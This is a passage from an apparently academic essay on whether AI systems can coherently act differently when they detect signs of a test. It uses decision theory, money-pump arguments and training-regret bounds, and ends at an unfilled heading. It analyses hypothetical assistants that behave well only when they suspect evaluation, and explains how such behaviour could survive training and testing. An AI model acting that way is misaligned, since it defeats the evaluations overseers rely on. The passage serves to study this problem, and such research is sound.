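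Chen and colleagues also consider systems that receive some information about which run they are in. If the developer commits to deploying a system only after a perfect record, enough tests will still detect a misaligned system almost every time, provided that every signal the system might receive has at least some fixed probability of appearing in each test. This condition allows signals that appear only in tests, such as a placeholder address. A misaligned system would behave well whenever it saw one, but it would still have to decide what to do when it saw an ordinary address, and some tests contain those too. The method fails if there is a reliable sign of real use, because the system can save its bad behaviour for inputs that no test contains. If the sign does appear in tests, but rarely, the developer needs many more tests. Suppose a system misbehaves half the time when it sees a feature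 that appears independently in one test in 1,000, and otherwise behaves well. It has a 61 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests and a less than 1 per cent chance of passing 10,000.

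## Is it incoherent to behave differently when being tested?

An AI system that behaves well when it sees a sign of a test and badly when it doesn't may be deceptive, but that does not make it incoherent. A money pump or a diachronic Dutch book exploits an agent whose earlier and later attitudes to the same situation conflict. A task with a "Test Customer" record and a task without one are different situations, and an agent can have good reasons, by its own standards, to act differently in them.

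### One prior, three policies

Suppose the assistant from the earlier example, which can send a refund request to a human reviewer for 60 dollars, conditionalizes. Its credence that the record will appear is 0.001. Its credence in a simulation will be 0.9 if the record appears and about 0.05 if it doesn't.

Three versions of this assistant could have the same credences but different values. All three count the 60 dollars as a cost. The first cares about real customers, who lose an average of 200 dollars if it skips the review. The second is indifferent to customers but values a tester's approval at 100 dollars, which it earns by ordering a review in a simulation. The third cares about a botched refund equally whether the customer is real or simulated. The table gives each version's choice, then the expected value in dollars of the chosen option and of the rejected one.

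| Version of the assistant | If the record appears | If no record appears |
|---|---|---|
| Protects real customers | Skips the review (−20 against −60) | Orders the review (−60 against −190) |
| Seeks testers' approval | Orders the review (+30 against 0) | Skips the review (0 against −55) |
| Values simulated customers equally | Orders the review (−60 against −200) | Orders the review (−60 against −200) |

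Each version maximizes one utility function under one prior. If a policy does a when E occurs and b when it does not, its expected utility is

$$EU = P(E)\,EU(a \mid E) + P(\neg E)\,EU(b \mid \neg E).$$

The choices of a and b affect only the first and second terms, respectively. An agent that conditionalizes will therefore want to do, after looking, what it would have planned beforehand, so nobody can charge it for changing its plan and then again for changing back.

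The second version is the one that worries testers, because it is careful only when it thinks someone is checking. All three versions are equally coherent, so a developer can't use coherence to rule this one out or to predict it. Predicting which version they will get requires knowing what training has led the system to value.

### Can any behaviour count as coherent?

Some utility function fits every possible policy. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for one. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and define

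$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Over a task of fixed length, the policy earns 1 at every step, and no other policy can earn more. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function of this kind, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about observed behaviour, since an agent might rank the history it produced above every other. Similarly, we can find a prior that fits any set of later credences. Because the utility function is constructed from the behaviour, we can't use it to predict a choice we don't already know about.

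As Shah explains, most of the axioms of expected utility theory concern choices between lotteries, which are options with uncertain results. If we only see an agent choose between histories that are guaranteed to happen, the axioms require only that its preferences be transitive, and we can always satisfy that with a suitable ranking of histories.

The objection is much weaker once we specify what the agent cares about. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers a traveller who goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying 50 dollars for each leg. The traveller has wasted 150 dollars if they care only about location and money, but if they care about whole journeys, they may just like round trips.

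Ngo still thinks Shah is broadly right, because some reasonable goals concern whole histories. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot of the world would show whether they had succeeded. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherence he had used, though he stood by the general argument.

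A compromise is to allow preferences over histories but ignore differences that nobody involved has reason to care about. For the assistant, the relevant features might be the money it spends, what happens to customers and what testers conclude. Behaviour can then count as incoherent, but whether it does depends partly on which features are on the list. A tester who left approval off the list would think the second version was throwing away 60 dollars every time the record appeared.

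### A preference that reverses

An agent that responds to a sign of a test becomes exploitable if seeing the sign changes its mind about how to respond. Suppose an assistant's default is to skip the review if the record appears. Before the task, it thinks ordering a review in that event would be worth 10 dollars more than skipping it. Its credence that the record will appear is 0.001, so it will pay up to one cent to change the default to "review if the record appears". But when it sees the record, it thinks skipping is worth 10 dollars more, and will pay up to 10 dollars to change back.

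The assistant ends with the arrangement it started with, having lost up to one cent if the record does not appear and up to $10.01 if it does. The two swaps alone can therefore guarantee a loss of at most one cent. An opponent who also sells the assistant a fair side bet that pays $10 if the record appears can raise the guaranteed loss to two cents.

A mistake in updating can cause a reversal even if the agent's values never change. One example is the assistant whose credence in a simulation moves to 0.5 instead of 0.9 when the record appears. Beforehand, it will pay up to four cents to have the review skipped if the record appears. Afterwards, it will pay up to 40 dollars to cancel the skip.

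How much an agent with such a preference loses depends on how it treats its own future choices. If it ignores the coming reversal, it accepts both swaps and suffers the whole loss.

If the agent foresees the reversal, the first swap is worthless to it, because it would only pay to undo the swap later. It keeps its cent and, if the record appears, skips the review, as it will then want to. But suppose the default had been to order the review. The agent now foresees that, if the record appears, it will pay 10 dollars to skip the review, which it currently considers 10 dollars worse than ordering it. The expected cost of this change is two cents, so the agent will pay up to two cents for a lock that prevents it. It then pays in every outcome for an arrangement it could have had for nothing by leaving the default alone.

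Foresight doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences either. An older money pump against such agents relied on backward induction, in which the agent works out its last choice first and reasons backward. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) object that this requires the agent to trust its future rationality even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally, and they offer a pump that avoids the problem. An assistant that cannot predict its own reaction to the record lacks this foresight anyway.

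An agent can also keep to its earlier plan. It pays a cent for the first swap and orders the review when the record appears. It has bought something it wanted at a price it considered fair, and nobody can charge it for changing back. The drawback is that by then it would rather skip the review, by a margin of 10 dollars.

Gustafsson argues against such "resolute" choice in a chapter of his book. His money pumps assume Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it could have had earlier. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the principle treats agents as if they had no memory.

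A language model can keep to a plan from earlier in the same conversation, but usually not to one it made in another run, unless training has built the plan into its parameters. If training has done that, a tester would find it hard to tell from the model's behaviour whether it is a resolute assistant or one whose preference never reversed.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky used exploitability to argue that advanced AI systems will behave as if maximizing expected utility, because any other agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, goes through the results people usually cite for this argument and replies that no theorem supports it.

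| Result | Content | Why it does not support the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | One can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | Does not mention dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar results; Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Do not mention dominated strategies |
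| Dutch book arguments | An agent is open to a sure loss if and only if its credences break the probability axioms or it does not conditionalize | Constrain credences but not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions have the structure of probabilities | Does not mention preferences or dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under a prior that gives every possible state positive probability | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

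The four axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Independence means that an agent that prefers A to B still prefers A when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option. Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that the agent would accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it, however small.

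Thornley does not dispute the Dutch book argument for conditionalization, so his critique does not remove the constraint on updating. The complete class theorem is the most relevant to test-dependent behaviour, because it concerns policies that respond to observations. All three versions of the refund assistant satisfy it.

Thornley mainly challenges completeness. An agent with a "preferential gap" between two options prefers neither but isn't indifferent, because slightly improving one wouldn't make the agent prefer it. In his example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still has none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. An assistant might have a similar gap between a faster refund process and a more private one. It could then choose the faster process whenever it saw signs of a test and the more private one otherwise, and no difference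 in expected utility would explain the pattern.

Gaps seem to expose an agent to a money pump. The agent could swap A for B, and then B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with something worse than it started with. Thornley points out that the agent doesn't have to make both swaps. It can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so after swapping A for B, it refuses A− and keeps B.

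He argues that this rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has given up A for a later choice between B and C, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. Taking C would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would be worse than A too, and an agent with foresight would not have given up A for a choice between two worse options.

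John Wentworth had suggested a simpler rule of swapping only for something strictly better. This also stops the pump, but Thornley notes that it can make the agent miss an improvement. An agent that starts with A will refuse to swap it for B, even if it could then swap B for a better version of A.

Thornley's rule also protects an agent with a gap between ordering a review and skipping it. The agent might pay a cent to change "skip if the record appears" to "review if the record appears". Once the record has appeared, it won't pay another cent to change back, because it would end up with the skip it gave up and be two cents poorer. Following the rule, like keeping to a plan, requires the agent to remember what it turned down.

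Commenters on Thornley's post objected that the results on his list are obviously theorems about coherence, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. They also pointed out that a system could satisfy the axioms in every case except a trivial one that never arises, which would hardly affect the argument about AI risk. Thornley answered that he was denying a weaker claim, that every agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. The commenters' point applies well to rare signs of a test, because a system can violate the axioms in its response to a sign that almost never appears and still look like an expected utility maximizer nearly all the time.

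Gustafsson has a stronger pump for completeness, in which the agent's preferences do compel each step. Decision-Tree Separability implies that choosing A− over B cannot be irrational once A is no longer available. But giving up A and ending with A− is irrational. If every irrational series of choices contains an irrational choice, that choice must have been giving up A. Gustafsson concludes that an agent must keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B, and he uses this requirement to build the pump.

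Thornley replies that this is about what rationality requires, while the prediction is about what AI systems will do. Supporting the prediction requires assuming that their choices never depend on options they can no longer reach, and any system that follows his rule violates that assumption. The dispute also affects the case for the other three axioms, because Gustafsson assumes completeness when he argues for them. He describes his argument for continuity as only "almost" a money-pump argument.

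In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to model an AI system's behaviour. He agrees that there is no money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some disaster, and still pay a penny when the chance is one in a billion. It spends a lot on protection against rare events, but it doesn't face a sure loss.

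Bales also questions whether capable systems would need to avoid every money pump. Majority voting can give company boards cyclic preferences, yet companies run this way survive in competitive markets. Someone who wants to exploit an AI system could feed it false information instead of looking for a cycle in its preferences. Removing every inconsistency would also take effort that developers could put into other improvements. Bales suggests that advanced systems may approximate expected utility maximizers mainly in the situations they are most likely to meet, or those in which someone is likely to exploit them. Situations that contain a rare sign of a test may be neither common nor likely to be exploited.

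### Ignoring signs of a test

A developer could try to prevent test-dependent behaviour by making the assistant ignore signs of a test. The usual way to calculate what this costs the assistant is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent that conditionalizes and maximizes expected utility:

$$\sum_i P(E_i)\,\max_a EU(a \mid E_i) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_i P(E_i)\,EU(a \mid E_i).$$

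The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the value of the best act chosen without looking. An agent that looks can still do what it would have done without looking, so it cannot expect to do worse. It expects to do strictly better if no single act is best after every possible observation.

The version of the assistant that protects real customers spends $60 on every task if it ignores the record. If it skips the review when the record appears, its expected cost in those tasks falls to $20, and its average cost over all tasks falls to $59.96. The record is therefore worth an average of four cents per task, or $40 in each task where it appears. The version that values simulated customers equally would order the review whether or not the record appears, so the record is worth nothing to it.

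The four-cent loss is an average, not a sure one. When the record appears and the customer is real, ignoring it saves 140 dollars, because the assistant orders a review it would otherwise have skipped. Ignoring the record wastes 60 dollars if the task is a simulation. With a credence of 0.9 that the task is a simulation, the assistant expects a net loss of 40 dollars from ignoring the record, but it will sometimes save money.

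The assistant can coherently ignore the record if it also ignored it when setting its earlier prices. Suppose its credence in a simulation stays at 0.05 when the record appears. If it would have paid only five cents for the called-off bet beforehand, its two prices agree. By its own credences, it also gives up nothing by ignoring the record, because it never expected the record to be informative.

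If the assistant would have paid 90 cents for the called-off bet, the prices differ by 85 cents, and an opponent can guarantee a gain of 0.085 cents per dollar staked. This assistant is also vulnerable to the pair of swaps. Beforehand, it will pay up to four cents to arrange for the review to be skipped if the record appears. Once the record has appeared, it estimates that skipping the review would cost 190 dollars on average, and it will pay up to 130 dollars to order the review instead. A developer could create this mismatch by training an assistant to disregard a sign when it appears without changing its general knowledge of such signs.

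Deleting these records before the assistant reads them would avoid the mismatch, because the assistant would never learn E and so would have no later price to conflict with the earlier one. It would still forgo the four cents. It would also have to know about the deletion, or it would wrongly treat the absence of a record as evidence of a real task. Another approach is to change the assistant's values and leave its beliefs alone, as in the version that values simulated customers equally. When that version sees the record, it will bet heavily that it is in a simulation but still order the review.

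Good's theorem measures value by the agent's own utility function, which the developer may not share. The version that seeks approval loses three cents per task when it can no longer see the record. But it will then skip the review in every task, including tests, which is what the developer needs to discover.

The theorem also assumes that looking has no side effects. If a developer releases only assistants that cannot recognize tests, an assistant may lose more than it gains by learning to recognize them. The theorem doesn't cover agents that don't maximize expected utility, either. Barrington's *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes training AI systems with absolute prohibitions that still tolerate small risks of a violation. In its example, Ronnie is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, with one chamber loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling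 it will lead to many other deaths. If the next chamber is empty, pulling the trigger will only frighten her.

Barrington treats a 1 per cent risk of killing as small enough to permit, so Ronnie should pull the trigger. But if Ronnie knew which chamber was next, he should not pull it in either case, because his duty forbids a certain killing if the chamber is loaded, and he would be frightening Amber for no reason if it is empty. Barrington does not say what this implies about free evidence, but by his present ranking Ronnie does better not to find out which chamber is next. Barrington argues that money pumps don't prove such an agent irrational, because they show only that it ends with a worse outcome, and it does not judge acts by their outcomes alone. An assistant with prohibitions of this kind could therefore prefer not to check for signs of a test, even if checking were free.

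## Does training remove incoherent responses to inputs it seldom contains?

If incoherent behaviour increases a system's loss on the training examples, enough training might remove it, even if nobody set out to make the system coherent. But if a sign that the system is being tested appears in only one training task in a thousand, a bad response to that sign adds very little to the average loss. Whether training corrects the response depends on how strongly it discourages the response at that frequency, and on whether good behaviour learned on common inputs carries over to rare ones.

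### The thesis that optimization produces coherence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that strong and general optimization eliminates behaviour that is worse than some easy, clearly visible alternative. Violations of coherence lead to such behaviour, so people should not be able to predict any specific, large violation in a highly optimized agent. If a violation is simple enough for people to foresee, the agent has the resources to remove it, and if it is large enough to matter to them, it does enough damage to be worth removing. The optimizer can remove violations without using any theorems, as long as it responds to particular losses, such as money wasted on taxi rides in a circle.

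An example in Arbital resembles the assistant that pays to change its default and then pays to change it back. A person has a 10 per cent chance of winning a million dollars, and pays a cent to swap it for a 9 per cent chance of five million. Two ten-sided dice settle the result. If the first die shows a nine, the person now has a choice between a certain million and a 90 per cent chance of five million, and pays another cent to swap back to the million. This second payment happens one time in ten. If it happened one time in a million, a process that learned only from actual losses would almost never encounter it.

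Yudkowsky describes a loophole that allows for cases like this. Some form of optimization could be strong enough to produce a very advanced agent but sure to overlook a particular kind of incoherence. The agent's own internal optimization would also have to leave the incoherence in place, or the agent would modify itself to remove it. He also expects optimization to remove an incoherence only if this has a "reasonable computational cost", and accepts that a completely harmless one might survive.

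An incoherent response to a "Test Customer" record could survive training. A tester can easily notice that the assistant's price for a bet on a simulation drops from 90 cents to 50. But training weights the resulting damage by how often the record appears, so an error large enough for people to notice can still do too little damage on average for training to correct.

The computer engineer Wei Dai has described three ways the thesis could fail. One is that an agent may meet situations very different from those it was optimized for, since no process can train it on every possible series of inputs. Dai adds that training on a broad enough range of inputs might produce an explicit expected utility maximizer. Such an agent would remain one in new situations, but its goals there could be hard to predict.

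Computation may also be expensive enough to make incoherence worth tolerating. In the earlier example, mishandling the record wastes an average of four cents per task, so a consistency check that costs five cents on every task isn't worthwhile. But the mistake wastes 40 dollars each time the record appears, so a check that ran only then could cost far more than five cents and still save money. This favours systems that use more computation when an input looks unusual.

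Finally, the people optimizing the agent may want it to stay incoherent. Dai cites Peter Eckersley's suggestion that an AI system could handle moral uncertainty by having sub-agents that represent different moral theories and choosing one at random to make each decision. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) makes a less drastic change, training agents with memory to act differently when they recognize that they lack knowledge. Ordinary training favours agents that act in new situations as if they knew the relevant probabilities. A developer might want the more cautious behaviour in an assistant that sees something strange, even if it violates the axioms of expected utility theory.

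Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more precise reason to expect rational behaviour in familiar situations. Suppose a system trains on many short episodes and then faces another of the same kind. If a different policy had a higher expected score in the new episode, it would also have scored higher in training, and training would have selected it. We should therefore expect the trained policy to act like a rational agent. But this argument compares average scores, and a policy that mishandles one episode in a thousand scores almost as well as one that handles them all, so training only weakly favours the better policy.

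Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that there is some pressure towards coherence. She replies to Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function by arguing that the preferences producing the behaviour can still conflict. In her example, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for five dollars a week, upgrades it to seven dollars for the morning classes, and then saves a dollar by restricting it to evenings. Someone could want exactly this series of purchases, but if the assistant wants better memberships and lower bills and weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and more coherent competitors may replace it.

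It is unclear how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that people still make incoherent choices between gambles like those in the dice example, despite hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts thinks an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the incoherence, can change its preferences, and faces a realistic chance of a loss large enough to make this a priority. The assistant faces a sure loss of 0.04 cents per dollar staked, and only if someone offers it the right bets. Grace also sees no internal pressure on a creature that values red balls more highly on Tuesdays, because its preferences are coherent. The same is true of an assistant that is careful only when it suspects a test, although its makers may have their own reasons to change it.

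### What the complete class theorem leaves open

The complete class theorem clarifies what successful optimization requires. Abraham Wald proved an early version in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947). The theorem compares policies by their expected losses in each possible state of the world. Roughly, every undominated policy is a best response to some prior over those states.

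Suppose the "Test Customer" record appears in 2 per cent of simulations and 0.01 per cent of real tasks. As before, a review costs $60, and skipping it costs an average of $200 if the customer is real. A policy that orders a review only when the record appears costs an average of $1.20 in a simulation and $199.99 in a real task. A second policy skips the review in a randomly chosen 98 per cent of tasks and, in the rest, orders a review unless the record appears. It costs an average of about $1.18 in a simulation and $197.20 in a real task, so it is better in both.

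No prior could recommend the dominated policy, because that policy spends more on protecting customers when there is evidence of a simulation. An assistant that seeks testers' approval does exactly this, but its policy is dominated only if approval has no value. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete preferences, but this matters less for training because a numerical training score ranks every result.

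*Complete Class* explains the proof geometrically. Each policy is a point on a graph, with its expected loss in a simulation on one axis and its expected loss in a real task on the other. Because an agent can choose between policies at random, it can achieve any point on the straight line between two policies. The achievable points therefore form a convex shape, and the undominated policies lie on its lower-left edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of that line determines the prior.

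This prior sometimes has to give a state zero probability. Suppose the assistant must report the probability that its task is a simulation before it sees anything, and its loss is the squared error. Always reporting zero is undominated, since any other report does worse when the task is real. But an agent that gave simulations any positive probability would report a number above zero. This can happen because there are infinitely many possible reports. With finitely many states, observations and actions, there is always a suitable prior that gives every state positive probability.

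A best response to a prior also leaves some behaviour undetermined. Lecture notes by Henrik Hult show that a policy's expected loss under a prior is also an average over the inputs it might receive. With finitely many inputs,

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_x m(x)\,\ell(x),$$

where m(x) is the probability of input x and ℓ(x) is the policy's expected loss when it receives x. To minimize the sum, the agent has to choose the best response to every input with positive weight. If m(x) is zero, its response to x makes no difference.

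In training, m(x) is the frequency of x in the training data. Minimizing the average loss, even perfectly, does not directly constrain the response to an input that never occurs there. Training compares averages and does not check each state separately, so that response might be dominated if it is bad in some state that training never included.

### Beliefs off the equilibrium path

Game theorists face the same problem. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others. Bayes' rule determines what players should believe at every point the strategies can reach, but not after a move that has probability zero in the equilibrium. Beliefs after such a move still matter because they affect how an opponent would respond, and that response may be the only reason a player avoids the move.

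David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a way to restrict such beliefs in their 1982 theory of sequential equilibrium. They imagined that players make every possible move with at least some small probability, used Bayes' rule to calculate the resulting beliefs, and let the probabilities of unintended moves shrink to zero. A belief is consistent with the equilibrium if it is a limit of beliefs calculated this way.

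Suppose an assistant considers a developer and an auditor equally likely to be running its test, and either might put a certain notice in the assistant's instructions by mistake. If the developer slips with probability ε and the auditor with probability 3ε, then on seeing the notice, the assistant's credence that the developer is responsible is 1/4, however small ε is. If the auditor slips with probability ε² instead, the credence is 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Both limits are consistent. As with a ranked list of priors, the requirement doesn't select one response, but the assistant's responses to different surprises must fit a single account of how slips happen.

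Rare training examples are a little like these slips, because ten tasks with a "Test Customer" record among a million give training some evidence about what such records mean. Game theorists can calculate a limit exactly, but training stops with some error remaining. If that error is larger than those ten tasks' contribution to the average, the assistant's response to the record may never reflect their evidence. A tester who then inserts the record is checking what the assistant does off its usual path.

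### How much an average can hide

The bounds below are a direct calculation, and none of the works cited here states them in this form. Define the regret of a response as the difference between its expected loss and that of the best possible response to the same input. Let r be a system's average regret in training, and let m be the training frequency of an input or class of inputs E. If the average regret is r_E when E occurs and r_other when it doesn't, then

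$$r = m\,r_E + (1-m)\,r_{\text{other}}, \quad\text{so}\quad r_E \le \frac{r}{m},$$

since regret is never negative. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and r is 0.001. For an input with a frequency of 0.1, regret on that input is at most 0.01. For a frequency of 0.001, the bound is 1, which was true anyway. Below that frequency, the average alone gives no information about how well the system handles the input.

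The same reasoning applies to a predictor trained on log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, use the standard result that a predictor's excess log loss over the best possible predictor equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities. This divergence is zero only when the probabilities are the same.

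Suppose that, when E occurs, the system has to predict whether H is true. Let f be the training frequency of H given E, and let q be the system's credence in H after seeing E. The divergence on E is at most r/m. Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation distance to the square root of half the divergence, then gives

$$|f-q| \le \sqrt{\frac{r}{2m}}, \qquad m\,|f-q| \le \sqrt{\frac{rm}{2}}.$$

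If the system's earlier prices match the training frequencies, its credence in E is m and its conditional credence in H given E is f. The left side of the second inequality is then E's contribution to the sure loss. When r is 0.001 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), the bounds are as follows.

| Training frequency of E | Divergence on E, in nats | Error in the later credence | Sure loss per dollar staked |
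|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | $0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.22 | $0.002 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.71 | $0.0007 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | No limit below 1 | $0.0001 |

In the last row, the sure loss is limited because a credence can't be wrong by more than 1. As E becomes rarer, the possible error in the response grows while the possible sure loss shrinks. Good average performance can therefore guarantee that a bookmaker gains almost nothing, yet leave the update on E almost unconstrained.

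Suppose a "Test Customer" record appears in one training task in a thousand, and 90 per cent of the tasks with that record are simulations. If training stops when the average loss is within 0.001 nats of its minimum, the divergence on those tasks could be as large as one nat. The assistant's credence that it is in a simulation could then be anywhere from about 0.24 to almost 1. A credence of 0.5, for example, has a divergence of 0.37 nats and adds 0.00037 to the average loss, so training could stop without correcting it.

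Nobody knows how far a language model's loss on real text is from the best possible. Feder and Urbanke can calculate the difference because they generate their own sequences, and their largest models come within 0.01 bits (about 0.007 nats) per symbol. Even with an excess loss that small, the bound on the error in a credence falls below 1 only for features present in more than about one prediction in 290. A language model's training loss also depends on its word predictions, so its credence that it is in a simulation affects the loss only when it changes those predictions.

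The assumption about earlier prices is just as important. Suppose the developer constructed every training task that contains a "Test Customer" record, so all of them are simulations. A well-trained assistant that sees the record will move to a credence close to 1 that it is in a simulation. But it may also have read that companies leave such names in live databases, so if a tester asks beforehand how likely a simulation would be given the record, it might answer 0.6. Its earlier and later prices then differ by about 40 cents, even though it has almost no regret on the training tasks. Adding more of these tasks wouldn't close the gap, because they train only the later price.

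### Bad responses that are coherent

High regret on an input does not by itself show that an agent is incoherent. The agent's two prices can agree and both be wrong, as with the assistant that would pay one cent both before and after seeing the placeholder address.

Feder and Urbanke showed this in a system that learned its behaviour. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences in which each symbol stood for a pair of items. The two items changed independently, each according to its own table of probabilities. At test time, they shuffled the symbols' labels, so the sequences no longer followed this pattern. They also calculated the predictions of a Bayesian predictor that assumed the test sequences were generated in the same way as the training sequences.

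After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor still lost 2.299 bits per symbol more than one that knew the true source, and the transformer lost 2.309 more. The Bayesian predictor is coherent because it always conditionalizes from a single prior. But that prior rules out the shuffled source, so the predictor does badly however much evidence it gets. The similar losses suggest that the transformer was failing for the same reason.

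A bad response can also come from a coherent goal that the developer did not intend. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse searching mazes where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner will score almost as well in training as one that looks for cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse that goes to the corner has high regret under the developer's intended goal, but its behaviour is optimal for the goal of reaching the corner.

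Their first theorem uses arithmetic similar to the bound on regret. Suppose a proportion α of training situations distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, and training finds some policy that scores within ε of the best possible, with scores between 0 and 1. If α is no greater than ε, one such policy pursues the substitute goal perfectly after deployment. If a proportion β of situations after deployment distinguish the goals, and pursuing the substitute can lower the score by more than C in each, that policy falls short of the best score by more than βC. The theorem proves that such a policy exists but does not prove that training will find it.

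Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose replacing the fixed training distribution with an adversary that looks for situations in which the current policy has the most regret. If training comes within ε of the best solution to this problem, the policy's regret is at most ε under any mixture of the same situations, regardless of how rare each one is. In their grid-world experiments, agents trained with existing methods of this kind pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained the standard way, but still did so sometimes.

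This guarantee requires that the developer can train the system on the rare situations and score it reliably in them. A constructed task with a "Test Customer" record can teach the assistant how to act when it sees such a record, but not how often these records belong to real customers. Reducing regret also doesn't make the earlier price match the later one. Training for coherence directly would require the adversary to look for observations on which the two prices disagree.

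### Why coherence might carry over

The bounds describe the worst case, in which all the remaining error falls on the rare input. But what a network learns from ordinary customer records may also improve its response to an unusual one. Language models, for example, are useful on new text because training improves their responses to more than the exact inputs it contained.

The best evidence comes from meta-training, in which a network with memory practises on many tasks from the same distribution and learns to adapt to each one. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) argued that this should produce Bayesian predictors, even though nobody builds Bayes' rule into the network. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 10 prediction tasks and 4 tasks that involved choosing between two uncertain rewards. The trained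 networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal Bayesian agents. In the examples they plotted, the two continued to match for 30 steps, although training episodes lasted only 20.

Feder and Urbanke examined something closer to a rare observation, the first appearance of a symbol in a sequence. Nothing has yet followed that symbol, so the network has no direct evidence about what comes next. Their eight-layer transformers learned when to infer this from what follows other symbols. They did so in a family of sequences where the other symbols provide indirect evidence, and came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor in every case tested. In a second family, where the other symbols provide no such evidence, the transformers correctly gave every next symbol almost the same probability.

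*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) investigates the beliefs behind such predictions. The researchers trained a transformer on coin tosses, with a new bias for each sequence. They then had it generate many long sequences without a prompt and recorded the proportion of heads in each, which revealed its implicit prior over the bias. Repeating this after a prompt of 32 tosses revealed its implicit posterior. Both distributions were close to the correct ones, so in this simple case the network's beliefs before and after the evidence were consistent with each other.

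Aswadi and colleagues also point out that a model's next-word probabilities define a single joint distribution over whole texts. A model therefore can't be incoherent about future text if all its prices come from this distribution. Let H be the proposition that a later line will identify the task as a simulation. The joint distribution gives a probability that the record will appear and such a line will follow. Dividing this by the probability that the record will appear gives exactly the model's later probability of H, however rare the record is and without any training. The price of H conditional on the record can differ from the later price only if one of them comes from somewhere else, such as the model's answer to a question about what the record would mean. Prices usually do come from such other sources when the model is an assistant that answers questions and makes choices.

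According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), a meta-trained network will behave like the Bayesian solution only if it can represent that solution and training finds it. Feder and Urbanke found that both size and training mattered when they hid the pair structure by changing the labels in every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer networks did slightly worse than a predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training came close to the Bayesian predictor that used them. A network can therefore learn a cruder rule that works well on average but fails where its difference from the Bayesian solution matters.

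How a transformer responds to unfamiliar tasks also depends on the range of tasks it was trained on. Aswadi and colleagues confirm an earlier finding that transformers trained on few tasks behave as if those were the only tasks that exist. With enough variety, they behave as if new tasks could come from the whole range, although this is not the best strategy for their training distribution. At intermediate levels of variety, a transformer may first learn the more general strategy and later abandon it for the narrower one, so more training can make its responses to unfamiliar tasks worse.

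A network may also carry over a mistaken certainty from its training. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) describes a network trained to fit curves that contained only a narrow band of frequencies. When later given curves with other frequencies, it did not fit them at all. A Bayesian with zero prior probability for those frequencies would do the same. Similarly, an assistant might ignore every sign that it is in a test if its training tasks never depended on whether it was in one.

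These experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. Feder and Urbanke studied transformers with at most 26 million parameters and no more than 64 symbols. They caution that matching the Bayesian predictor's loss does not prove that a network computes a posterior, and they expect the correspondence to fail when training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources. Signs that a model is being tested are a likely example, because developers keep changing their tests and a model learns about many of them from descriptions rather than by taking them.

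## How coherently do current learned models update?

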